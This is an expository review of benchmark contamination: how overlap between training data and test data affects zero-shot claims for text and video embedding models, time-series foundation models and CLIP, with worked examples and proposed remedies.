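In a GitHub discussion of a code change by x-tabdeveloping, a project collaborator, one commenter suggested instead leaving the existing benchmark alone and creating a separate one for certified zero-shot results. The commenter also argued that keeping the evaluation data secret would prevent overfitting more reliably. Secrecy does stop developers from training on the test items, but it would not stop in-domain training if the same dataset had a public training split.

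*MMTEB* (2025), which extended MTEB to many languages, introduced what it called a "zero-shot English benchmark". Such a benchmark can use datasets that developers rarely train on today, but whether a result is zero-shot also depends on the model. Once developers train a model on those datasets, its results are in-domain, even if the benchmark is called zero-shot.

### How a near-copy passes as unseen

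The zero-shot score depends on the list of dataset names, so a dataset with a different name counts as unseen no matter how similar it is. Suppose a benchmark has 20 datasets. Model A was trained on the training split of one of them. Model B was trained on none of the 20, but its training data includes close copies of five, which have the same source texts and label schemes but different names. Suppose training on a dataset or its copy adds 12 points on the matching test, about as much as LLaVA-Video gained on PerceptionTest.

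| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets in training | 1 | 0 |
| Close copies in training | 0 | 5 |
| Zero-shot score | 1 − 1/20 = 95% | 1 − 0/20 = 100% |
| Score if copies counted | 95% | 1 − 5/20 = 75% |
| Gain in average result | 12/20 = 0.6 points | 60/20 = 3.0 points |

Model B has the better zero-shot score and benefits five times as much from overlap. Chung and colleagues call their metric a coarse estimate of how in-domain a model is. It is useful for declared training splits but does not account for overlap that comes through another dataset.

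### MVEB's overlap table

*MVEB* (El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to video. Its benchmark, built on MTEB's software, has 23 core tasks involving video, text and sound. The paper tested 33 models and compared each one's declared training data with the names of the 23 tasks.

| Tasks found in declared training data | Zero-shot share | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
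| None | 100% | 11 |
| 1 of 23 | 96% | 8 |
| 4 of 23 | 83% | 2 |
| 8 of 23 | 65% | 5 |
| Not enough disclosed | NA | 7 |

Eleven models had no reported overlap and 15 had some. El Assadi and colleagues marked the other seven NA because they did not want to assign them an optimistic 100%. This avoids the main fault of MTEB's first filter, which grouped models with unknown training data with those that had a perfect score. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which leads the benchmark's separate leaderboard for text and video, is one of the seven, so readers can't tell from the table whether its lead is zero-shot.

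*MVEB* uses "zero-shot" in two senses. It describes all 33 models as evaluated zero-shot, meaning that nobody fine-tuned them for the individual tasks. In its overlap table, a dataset is zero-shot for a model if it was not in that model's training data. A model can therefore be evaluated zero-shot and still have a zero-shot share of 65%.

A single percentage also doesn't show which tasks overlap with the training data. The two models at 83% are from the eBind family, and all four of their overlapping tasks are among the benchmark's ten retrieval tasks. Three of the models at 65% are from the PE-AV family, which was trained on datasets behind six of those ten tasks. For retrieval alone, the zero-shot share is therefore 60% for these eBind models and 40% for the PE-AV models.

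These two families also have the four highest retrieval averages, from 59.6 to 62.3. The best model with no declared overlap, e5-omni-7B, is close behind at 59.4. El Assadi and colleagues cite the strong results of these fairly small models as evidence that how well the training data matches the task matters more than model size. Training on the benchmark's own datasets is the closest match possible, so part of these families' lead may not carry over to new material.

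Results on individual datasets show the same pattern. In one kind of retrieval task, the model must find the sound that matches a given video and text. Scores are nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and are higher when the right answer is nearer the top of the model's first ten results. The table compares the five eBind and PE-AV models with the seven sound-capable models that declared no overlap. The eBind and PE-AV models had trained on AudioCaps but did not declare training on YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos.

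| Finding a sound from video and text | Five eBind and PE-AV models | Seven models with no declared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 78.7 to 86.5 | 21.8 to 66.4 |
| YouCook2 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 16.4 to 51.8 |

The ranking of the groups reverses completely between the first row and the second. In-domain training could explain the first row, but the second probably has another cause as well. Much of the useful sound in YouCook2 is spoken narration, and the eBind and PE-AV models may be poor at processing speech. The comparison is consistent with an effect of overlap but does not measure that effect.

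MVEB also contains a likely case of the near-copy problem. One core task uses Kinetics-700, and the overlap table lists a share of 100% for three versions of a model called X-CLIP. El Assadi and colleagues also tested the models on matching videos to class names from Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-600. The three X-CLIP versions were 15.7 to 18.1 points less accurate on Kinetics-600 than on Kinetics-400. No other model's accuracy was more than 4.8 points lower.

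Training on Kinetics-400 would produce this pattern, because X-CLIP would then classify the 400 original classes much more accurately than the later ones. The scores alone do not prove that X-CLIP was trained on Kinetics-400. If it was, comparing dataset names could miss the overlap, even though Kinetics-700 extends Kinetics-400.

For some models, the percentage includes tasks they did not run. The eight models at 96% are versions of V-JEPA 2, which learns from video alone. Their one overlapping task combines video with sound, but they cannot process sound, and their results count only towards a separate leaderboard of nine video tasks. The percentage would be more informative if it were calculated only from the tasks each model ran.

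### Whether in-domain models lose more when texts change

If a model did well on a dataset because it had learned the wording of the texts, rewriting them should remove much of the advantage. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) provides a rough test of this. It uses a language model to rewrite the test texts of existing embedding benchmarks in eight ways, including paraphrasing, changing the style, expanding, summarizing and translating. Human raters judged that the rewritten English texts generally kept their meaning.

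Frank and Afli tested 11 models on 19 English datasets, which gives 209 model-dataset pairs. They used MTEB's records to sort the pairs by known overlap and left out 19 whose status was unknown.

| Known overlap with training | Pairs | Average drop after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No | 157 | 8.84 points |
| Yes | 33 | 8.35 points |

The models with known overlap lost slightly less, by 0.49 points. Frank and Afli call the analysis exploratory and ran it mainly to check whether overlap could explain why English results fell more than multilingual ones. On the multilingual datasets, 103 of the 104 pairs with a known status had no overlap, so a similar comparison there would have only one pair with overlap.

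The English result is evidence against the worry that in-domain scores depend on a dataset's exact wording and collapse when the wording changes. It does not show that in-domain training has no effect on scores. Suppose that, after rewording, a model with overlap falls from 80 to 72 and a model without it falls from 70 to 62. Both lose 8 points, so the first keeps its 10-point lead.

Much of what a model learns from the training split also applies to reworded questions. A paraphrased question about a lost bank card still belongs to the same category, so a model that has learned the benchmark's categories can use that knowledge to classify it.

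The two groups may also differ in their share of multilingual models. Translation hurt English-only models most, and leaving out the translated versions cut the average English drop from 8.41 to 4.56 points. If the 33 overlapping pairs included a larger share of multilingual models, that alone could have lowered their average drop and hidden a real effect of overlap. Some pairs in the larger group may also have undocumented overlap, as Frank and Afli acknowledge, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

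Overlapping data can be easier for reasons unrelated to training. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes models trained to make judgements about recorded sessions. Of its 200 held-out sessions, 56 turned out to overlap with the training records. A model that had trained on none of them had a coding accuracy of 83.9% on those 56 sessions and 68.1% on the other 144.

Removing the overlapping sessions would therefore lower the untrained model's accuracy from about 72.5% to 68.1%, a fall of 4.4 points that training cannot explain. The trained models lost 1.5 to 3.8 points when the researchers removed the same sessions. Without the untrained model for comparison, a reader could easily have attributed that loss to training on the overlapping sessions.

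The same caution applies to the HTEB result, since the overlapping and non-overlapping pairs involve different mixes of datasets. A firmer test would be to train one copy of a model with a dataset's training split and another without it, then test both on the original and rewritten versions of that dataset. The gap between the copies on the original texts would measure the benefit of in-domain training, and the gap on the rewritten texts would show how much of that benefit remains when the wording changes.

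## Forecasting tests whose series or periods appear in training

A *time series* is a list of measurements in time order, such as a region's hourly electricity demand. Forecasters traditionally fit a separate model to each dataset. Developers of a *time-series foundation model* train a single model on a large collection of series from many fields, and it then forecasts a new series from that series' recent values without further training. Examples include Chronos from Amazon, TimesFM from Google and Moirai from Salesforce. Developers usually report these models' scores on benchmark series as zero-shot.

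Forecasting complicates the meaning of "zero-shot" because training can include one period of a series and the test another. A training series and a different test series can also record the same event.

### Three kinds of overlap in time

Suppose a test requires a model to forecast series s* over a period P. Let the training mixture T be the set of pairs (s, t) for which the model trained on the value of series s at time t.

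- *Same-period overlap*: T contains (s*, t) for some t in P, so the model trained on values it must now predict.
- *Earlier-history overlap*: T contains (s*, t) only for times before P.
- *Correlated-series overlap*: T contains (s, t) for times in P, where s is a different series that moves with s* over that period.

Correlated-series overlap is the least obvious kind. For example, suppose two neighbouring regions, North and South, go through the same cold week in January. Demand in North climbs by 30% from Monday to Thursday and falls back by Sunday. A model trains on North's demand for that week but never on South's. In the test, the model receives South's demand up to Monday night and has to forecast the rest of the week. South's demand has started to rise just as North's did, so the model can base its forecast on the shape it learned from North. A forecaster working on that Monday night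 could not have known North's demand for Thursday.

### The dispute over earlier history

Researchers agree that training on data from the test period spoils a test, but they disagree on whether training on earlier data from the same series does too. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), who introduced the 100-task forecasting benchmark *fev-bench*, distinguish exposure to a benchmark's test split from training on its training split, which usually holds the earlier part of the same series. Exposure to the test split directly inflates accuracy. They argue that training on the earlier part also breaks the zero-shot setting, because the model has already seen the series it must forecast.

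Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, use "zero-shot" to mean that nobody estimates parameters for the target series. The model receives the recent history as input, and its weights stay fixed. They treat whether pretraining included the target as a separate question. Training on the target's earlier history is not leakage by itself, because those values were available when the forecast was made and any forecaster would have used them. Their concern is exposure to the outcomes the model is supposed to predict, or to any other information that was unavailable at that time.

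Each definition suits a different use of the score. Chen and Wang's running example is a set of series on inflation, output growth and interest rates. The past values of such series are public, so the next model will probably have trained on them too. A central bank choosing a model to forecast these series can therefore use scores from a test that allowed training on their past values. A shop forecasting sales from its own private records needs scores that meet fev-bench's definition, because no model will have trained on those records.

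Chen and Wang's definition works only if it refers solely to what happens after pretraining, because a model pretrained on ten years of a country's inflation has parameters fitted partly to that series. The definition also doesn't name a held-out unit, whereas fev-bench uses the dataset at a given sampling frequency.

The choice of definition affects how current models are described. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, reserves the last 10% of each series for testing. According to Chen and Wang, its records show no test-data leakage for Moirai-2.0, TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) likewise limits its main comparison to models with "no test-data leakage". On fev-bench, which counts any training on a dataset as overlap, Moirai-2.0 has reported overlap on 28% of tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on 10% and Chronos-2 on none. The two benchmarks contain different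 datasets, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference.

### Tracing 401 datasets

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) classified how each model's developers had used each dataset: for pretraining only, split into training and test periods, or for zero-shot testing. To do this, they had to read papers and appendices closely, and sometimes the source code. The study first appeared in October 2025, and a version from early 2026 covers 22 models.

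Of the 401 datasets identified, only 6%, about 24, had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. The same series on Australian electricity demand was pretraining data for Lag-Llama and Timer, was split by time into training and test periods for Moirai, and was a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM.

Dataset names did not reliably identify overlap. One electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Another dataset is a subset of the Australian series with its values divided by 1,000. Conversely, two collections cite the same source for their 2015 ride-hailing data, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. A reliable check therefore has to compare the values and allow for rescaling and resampling.

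The study identified several published comparisons with test data that had already been used in pretraining:

- FoundTS, a benchmark later published as TSFM-Bench, included three test datasets on which the developers of TimesFM, UniTS or TTM had pretrained.
- Saravanan and colleagues tested models on the Electricity dataset, which was in the pretraining data of every foundation model they compared.
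- Montet and colleagues used Spanish energy data that was also in the tested models' pretraining data. Chronos had an error of 4.854 on their percentage measure, compared with 8.102 for the best model that was not a foundation model. That is 40% lower, but the two models also differ in design and in their other training data.

### The "47% - 184%" figure

For FoundTS, Meyer and colleagues report that overlap led to a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best models without overlap. That range cannot be right as written, because mean squared error is never negative and so cannot fall by more than 100%.

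They give no formula, but they probably divided by the wrong error. Let e_c be the error of the best model without overlap and e_o the error of the model with it. The usual percentage reduction is (e_c − e_o)/e_c. Dividing by e_o instead gives a figure x that can exceed 100%, and the true reduction is then x/(1 + x). If they did this, 47% should be 32% and 184% should be 65%. It would also be inconsistent with the rest of the study, where they divide by the error of the model without overlap. The correction remains an inference until someone recalculates it from the benchmark's results.

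*Position* (2026) notes that TSFM-Bench calculates errors separately for each forecast length. Meyer and colleagues do not say whether their range covers different datasets, different lengths or both.

Even the corrected range is a large advantage. On datasets without known overlap, the best foundation model's reported lead is between 0.3% and 14%, or at most about 12% if the same correction applies. The comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap, because the datasets also differ in other ways and some models may suit them better.

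### Retraining Moirai without the overlap

The original Moirai models had trained on some of GIFT-Eval's data. In a more direct comparison, Aksu and colleagues trained new versions on a similar collection that excluded the benchmark's datasets, then tested both. The original models did better on the affected datasets in most cases, and their advantage grew with the length of the forecast.

Meyer and colleagues summarized part of these results using MAPE, the average error as a percentage of the true value. The original models' MAPE was lower by 8 percentage points for short forecasts, 15 for medium ones and 29 for long ones. The advantage averaged 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one.

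The table behind these averages appears to contain a copying error. Its medium and long results for hourly Seattle traffic are identical to the short and medium results for another dataset, M_DENSE. The pattern remains if both copies are left out. The averages become 7, 12 and 30 points for short, medium and long forecasts, and 7 and 29 points for the small and large models.

The two papers also describe the overlap differently. Aksu and colleagues attribute the effect to leakage from training sets, which would mean the models had trained on earlier parts of the test series. Meyer and colleagues write that the original models had been exposed to the test data. If Aksu and colleagues are right, the experiment supports fev-bench's stricter definition, because training on the earlier part of a series can considerably improve forecasts of the later part.

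### Rain gauges that Chronos had seen

More recently, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* Chronos's training files contain daily rainfall from some US gauges but apparently not from others in the same network. The researchers compared 299 test windows from the included gauges with 300 windows from the other gauges over the same years. They matched every value in the first group to the training files. In each window, the model received 512 days of rainfall and forecast the next 64.

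Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Those gauges were probably harder to forecast, since five models with no record of training on them did worse on them too. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers estimated that any advantage from training on a gauge was below about 5 to 6% of cross-entropy, the error measure used to train Chronos. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more, so it is good evidence against a large effect on these gauges but weaker evidence against a modest one.

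The estimate covers only same-period overlap. Rainfall at the other gauges had a median correlation of 0.63 with rainfall at nearby gauges in the training data, so correlated series could have improved the forecasts for both groups.

To find out when overlap would matter, Yang and colleagues continued training six models on rainfall data into which they had inserted certain windows a known number of times. They recorded how many exposures a model needed before it fitted an exact copy measurably better than unseen windows. The larger of two Chronos models needed 8 to 10 and the smaller one 20. Lag-Llama needed 80, and Moirai showed no effect even after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of these records only about once, and almost never a whole test window.

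Repetition in the training data might explain why this result differs from the much larger advantages reported elsewhere. A popular benchmark dataset that appears in several collections under different names could enter training many times, while data from a single rain gauge probably would not. Nobody has tested this explanation on the contested comparisons. It also fits the results for Moirai poorly, since overlap seemed to help the model on GIFT-Eval, but the model did not memorize planted rainfall data.

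### What a correlated series can reveal

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on forecasting metro ridership in Madrid. Two models were trained on bus, road and train data, but no metro data. The first model's training data stopped before the test period, while the second model's included the same series extended through it. The second model's average error was 43% lower (248.24, compared with 439.14). Almost all the training series were closely related to metro ridership, so this is close to the largest effect one could expect.

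Meyer and colleagues then used the stock market crash of early 2020 to test a case where the overlapping data made up a smaller share of the training set. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX, and tested it on the American S&P 500. In one version the training data for the indices ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. The additional year made up about 1,600 of the 205,000 training values.

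Up to the start of May, the average error was 12% lower with the 2020 data than without them (190 versus 217). The model with the 2020 data did better in eight of ten runs. If each run were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about one time in 18. For the rest of the year, the two versions had almost the same average error.

The model trained on the 2020 data may instead have done better because it had learned what crashes look like in general, which would be a legitimate skill. The other model had trained on stock prices from a period with no comparable crash. Adding an earlier crash, such as that of 2008, to its training data would help separate the two explanations.

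Yang and colleagues found that some models gain more than others from related series. TimesFM fitted windows better after 40 exposures to near-copies of those windows, or after 20 exposures to blends of the windows with other series. The other models showed weak or no effects.

### Remedies and their costs

Benchmark designers have tried four main remedies, which protect against different kinds of overlap.

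| Remedy | Same period | Earlier history | Correlated series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported flags | if developers report it | if developers report it | no |
| Fresh datasets | until developers train on them | until developers train on them | no, if the period is already past |
| Withheld test data | yes | no, if the history is public | no, if the period is already past |
| Forecasts registered in advance | yes | no | yes |

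Self-reported flags require the least effort. For fev-bench, developers must declare whether they trained on any part of each task's dataset at the same frequency. Shchur and colleagues consider this the only practical option for a public benchmark, since detecting training data from a model's behaviour (membership inference) remains unsolved. Like MTEB's zero-shot score, the flag depends on developers recognizing and reporting the overlap.

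The fev-bench flag also doesn't cover versions of a series sampled at another frequency. Meyer and colleagues argue that these should count as overlap, because hourly and daily records of the same process rise and fall together. For example, Chronos's pretraining data includes solar power from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals, and GIFT-Eval tests solar power in Alabama at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals. Under fev-bench's rule, only the hourly version would count.

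When a developer reports overlap, fev-bench replaces the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an earlier model with no reported overlap. Dropping the task for one model would make its average incomparable with the others, and dropping it for every model would gradually shrink the benchmark. Part of a flagged model's average therefore comes from Chronos-Bolt, which supplies Moirai-2.0's score on 28 of the 100 tasks. Several of the benchmark's creators also develop Chronos, but the replacements do not seem to determine the ranking. With Moirai-2.0 left out, removing the ten tasks flagged for any other model did not change the order of the remaining models.

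Building a test from **fresh datasets** takes more work. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, collected 50 datasets from governments, companies, public repositories and competitions, and used automated checks and human review to remove faulty series. They describe the resulting 98 tasks as strictly zero-shot. But they chose datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and a developer could still have trained on them. Shchur and colleagues point out that nothing prevents future developers from training on them either.

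*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) addresses this expiry problem with TimesX, a benchmark that can be refreshed automatically. The paper recommends testing a model only on events after its training cutoff. Moirai-2.0 has no known overlap with the test data from before or after June 2024, and as expected, its error was nearly the same in both periods (0.691 before and 0.696 after).

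A change in score after the cutoff would be harder to interpret. In the rain-gauge study, data from after June 2024 were easier to forecast than older data, by about twice the difference the researchers were trying to measure. Comparing the two periods would therefore mostly have measured a change in rainfall patterns.

Withholding test data, as forecasting competitions do, keeps the answers from developers. Shchur and colleagues note two drawbacks: organizers must limit the number of submissions, and researchers cannot see which series their model forecasts badly. Withholding the data also does not prevent training on correlated series. If the hidden values come from last winter, a model may have trained on public data from the same weeks.

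**Registering forecasts in advance** closes that gap. *TS-Arena* (2026), whose contact author also led the lineage study, describes a platform that does this for 186 electricity series from Germany, Finland and the United States. Each round supplies the latest 1,000 values of each series. Participants must submit a forecast before the next value arrives, which gives them at most 15 minutes or an hour, depending on how often the series updates. The forecasts cover the next one or three days, and the platform scores them once the real values arrive. Nobody can have trained on those values, or on any other series from the same days.

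The first published results come from a backtest on stored data from 2025, so they are weaker evidence than the live protocol would provide. The backtest evaluates each model only from its release date onward, so the model should not have trained on the values it forecast. Of the 20 foundation models, 18 ranked above the best simple baseline, which repeats values from the previous cycle. Their advantage over simple methods on these series therefore does not depend on same-period or correlated-series overlap.

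Shchur and colleagues object that when models are tested on future data, researchers may have to wait months for the outcomes. TS-Arena avoids long waits by using short forecasts, but it cannot quickly test a model on monthly or yearly data. All its series come from the energy sector. After a year of data, the top models' confidence intervals still overlapped.

*TS-Arena* concludes that its protocol's design rules out information leakage. This is true by Chen and Wang's standard but not by fev-bench's, because a model may have trained on earlier years of the same electricity series. To call a TS-Arena score zero-shot in fev-bench's sense, developers would also have to show that they kept those years out of training.

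## Web-scale training data and concepts already seen

Unlike the training mixtures discussed so far, which mostly contained datasets that developers had picked by name, a web crawl contains whatever a program found online. LAION-400M, for example, is a public collection of about 400 million images with accompanying text, taken from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Many benchmark images also come from public websites such as Flickr, so a crawl can pick up test images, altered copies of them and many other pictures of the same things. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, reports that some filters for high-quality text even raise the proportion of leaked benchmark samples.

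*Item overlap* means that the training data contain a test item or a near-copy of it. *Concept overlap* means that they contain other examples of a concept in the test, such as other photographs of goldfish. Concept overlap resembles the class overlap between curated datasets, except that the captions come from whoever posted the pictures and do not follow any benchmark's label scheme. Researchers can delete copied items but can hardly delete every everyday concept, so they usually ask how often a concept occurs.

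### CLIP's duplicate analysis

Researchers had measured item overlap before CLIP. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) found that 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had near-copies in JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. Removing those validation images from the test barely changed the results.

Radford and colleagues considered deleting duplicates before training CLIP but decided against it. They would have had to know every future test in advance, and each new benchmark would have required expensive retraining. Instead, they ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets after training and divided each test into images with a near-copy in the training data (Overlap) and the rest (Clean). Their main measure was the accuracy on all images minus the accuracy on the Clean ones. If p is the share of test images in Overlap, then

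All − Clean = p × (Overlap − Clean).

A small p therefore keeps the effect on the benchmark small, even if the model does much better on the copied images.

The median overlap was 2.2%, and nine datasets had none. Overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 0.1 points. The largest increase was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a bird benchmark with 12.1% overlap, or about 5 points on the copied images alone. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photo was taken, had the most overlap (21.5%), but accuracy on it rose only 0.2 points. The text paired with the copies often did not mention the location, so training on them may have taught the model little about the answers.

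Radford and colleagues named two weaknesses of this method. They could not check how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images, and the copied images might be easier or harder than the rest. On Kinetics-700, accuracy appeared to be 20 points lower on the overlapping items because many of them were black transition frames. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) called the analysis "not rigorous" because of the second weakness.

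Later developers have sometimes removed copies of test images before training. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, deleted near-copies from its pool, which affected about 2.8% of the downloaded samples. Removing copies hardly matters when the overlap is tiny. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) confirmed copies of only 15 of 25,417 test images, and removing them changed average retrieval scores by at most 0.02 points.

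### Test images in LAION

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for benchmark images in several large training sets. They used a CLIP model to turn each image into a vector and compared vectors by cosine similarity. They counted a similarity of at least 0.98 as hard leakage (an identical image) and one from 0.95 to 0.98 as soft leakage (a nearly identical image).

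A search of LAION found matches for 10.67% of the test images from OpenImages, 9.60% from TextCaps, 4.64% from ImageNet, 4.59% from COCO and 1.81% from Flickr30k. The search probably missed many altered copies, because the 0.95 threshold found only 16% of them in a trial with rotated, cropped, recoloured and otherwise altered images. Some matches could also be false. The trial produced at most about two false matches per ten million pairs, but the search compared each test image with 407 million others. Ramos and colleagues note that soft matches often show the same person or object in a different pose, so some are separate photographs.

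To measure the effect on zero-shot classification, they tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, on ImageNet's validation images.

| ImageNet validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2% |
| Hard leakage | 271 | 60.2% |
| Soft leakage | 2,281 | 67.7% |
| Without soft leakage | the rest | 53.5% |
| Random sample | 2,281 | 54.8% |

The model did 14.1 points better on the soft-leaked images than on the rest. Because these images make up 4.6% of the test, they raised the overall score by only 0.6 points.

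Ramos and colleagues took the gap as strong evidence that the model had benefited from training on the leaked images. If so, identical copies should help at least as much as near-copies, but they gave an advantage of only about 6 points. The small sample of 271 may partly explain this. Alternatively, images with many lookalikes online may show common objects in typical views, which any model would find easier.

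The retrieval results fit memorization better. For each Flickr30k image, the same model had to find the matching caption among 31,783. It ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of hard-leaked images and 36.0% of images without hard leakage. For soft leakage, the figures were 34.9% with leakage and 33.1% without, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated samples.

Overlap can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found identical copies of 789 ImageNet validation images in ImageNet's training split, and 778 of them had a different label there. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on that split, was right on 29.2% of those 778, compared with 80.4% of all validation images. The low accuracy suggests that the model had learned the training labels. Some of these images may be ambiguous, but a model choosing evenly between two plausible labels would be right about half the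 time.

### Removing similar images and retraining

Comparing a model's results on leaked test images with its results on the other test images cannot show how it would have done without training on the leaked ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing images from LAION and retraining CLIP.

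ImageNet-Sketch is a test made up of sketches of ImageNet's classes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs do badly on it, while CLIP does well. LAION contains many sketches, including near-copies of 3.1% of the test images. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with a near-copy in LAION and 35% on those with no similar image.

The researchers started from a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million images. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than that. The remaining LAION images were therefore no closer to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. The researchers also added ImageNet's training split to the dataset.

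| Images removed before training | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R (drawings, paintings and other renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those similar to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 36 points below CLIP. Removing the similar images reduced CLIP's advantage by about 5 points, far less than one would expect from the 34-point gap between duplicated and unfamiliar sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similar images contribute to CLIP's results but do not mainly explain them.

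They had removed a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled a test image, but left other sketches in place. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as sketches, and found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the reduced training set. They then used the classifiers to extract 57 million photographs from LAION. CLIP trained on these photographs scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. The model trained only on photographs did slightly better on photographs (39.7% against 37.0%).

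The strict filter had also discarded many ambiguous images, which could have contributed to the drop. But when the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions recovered to 40.8%. They wrote that this result directly challenges their earlier one. The two results are compatible, though, because the first shows that CLIP does not need close matches to the test images, and the second shows that it depends heavily on training images in the same style.

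*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested cases between those extremes. They trained small CLIP models on controlled data mixtures of about the same size, then tested them on sketches of selected classes. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, and adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3%. The other styles alone therefore produced a little over 40% of the improvement seen when the training data also included sketches of the tested classes.

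Training on sketches of some test classes slightly lowered accuracy on the others, to 28.1%, perhaps because the model had learned that a sketch always belongs to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Training instead on sketches of classes outside the test raised accuracy to 36.9%.

Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, had seen a similar limit with MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They found almost no images resembling MNIST digits in CLIP's training data, and the model scored 88%, lower than a simple classifier using raw pixels. They called it naive to hope that a large enough dataset makes all data "effectively in-distribution."

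### How often a concept occurs

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied the frequency of 4,029 concepts. The concepts were class names from 17 classification benchmarks and nouns from the captions or prompts of ten other benchmarks. The researchers counted each concept in five training datasets as follows:

1. They reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and recorded which captions contained each one. A concept of several words had to have all its words in the same caption.
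2. They ran RAM++, an image-tagging model, to find the images that showed the concept.
3. They counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the image contained it.

The last step matters because captions often do not describe their images. The caption and image shared no concept in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

The researchers compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. If f is a concept's frequency, accuracy on that concept followed roughly

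accuracy = a + b log₁₀ f,

where a and b depend on the model and task. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore goes with multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Suppose b is 10 points. A concept with 10,000 examples would score 10 points higher than one with 1,000, and the next 10 points would take 100,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues concluded that the models' success comes largely from having trained on the test concepts and does not constitute zero-shot generalization.

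Near-copies of test images could have produced the same trend, since common concepts are likely to have more of them. To check, the researchers removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test images and trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

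These controls make item overlap an unlikely explanation, but they don't fully separate frequency from difficulty, because the researchers compared different concepts and rare ones may also be harder to recognize. Their test of 290 rare concepts, *Let It Wag!*, includes the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with similar animals. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. A better test of the "exponential" claim would compare accuracy on the same concept after training on different numbers of examples of it. Web datasets are poorly suited to this because their concept frequencies are too similar, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the four datasets compared.

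### Familiar concepts in new images

Recognizing a common concept in a new picture is still generalization. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and correctly identifies a new one has not memorized the answer. Udandarao and colleagues' results are compatible with that view. They show that CLIP is usually not zero-shot with respect to concepts, but its developers had claimed only that the datasets were unseen. In practice, though, users can infer little about performance on rare objects from a high score on common ones.

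Test examples can also combine familiar concepts in new ways. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on images and captions whose objects each occurred in the training data but never all together. CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar combinations when finding the image for a caption, and slightly worse when finding the caption for an image. In both tasks, the average frequency of the individual objects in the training data predicted its success.

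This is good evidence that CLIP learns about objects separately and can combine them, but "never all together" is a fairly weak condition. A caption with four objects would count as new even if three of them often occurred together in training. The count also missed any object that was in a training image but not in its caption, so some of the "new" combinations may have been in the images. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only physical objects, and other concepts may not combine so easily. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that "black" means much the same for shoes and horses, while "before a game" looks very different from "before an exam".

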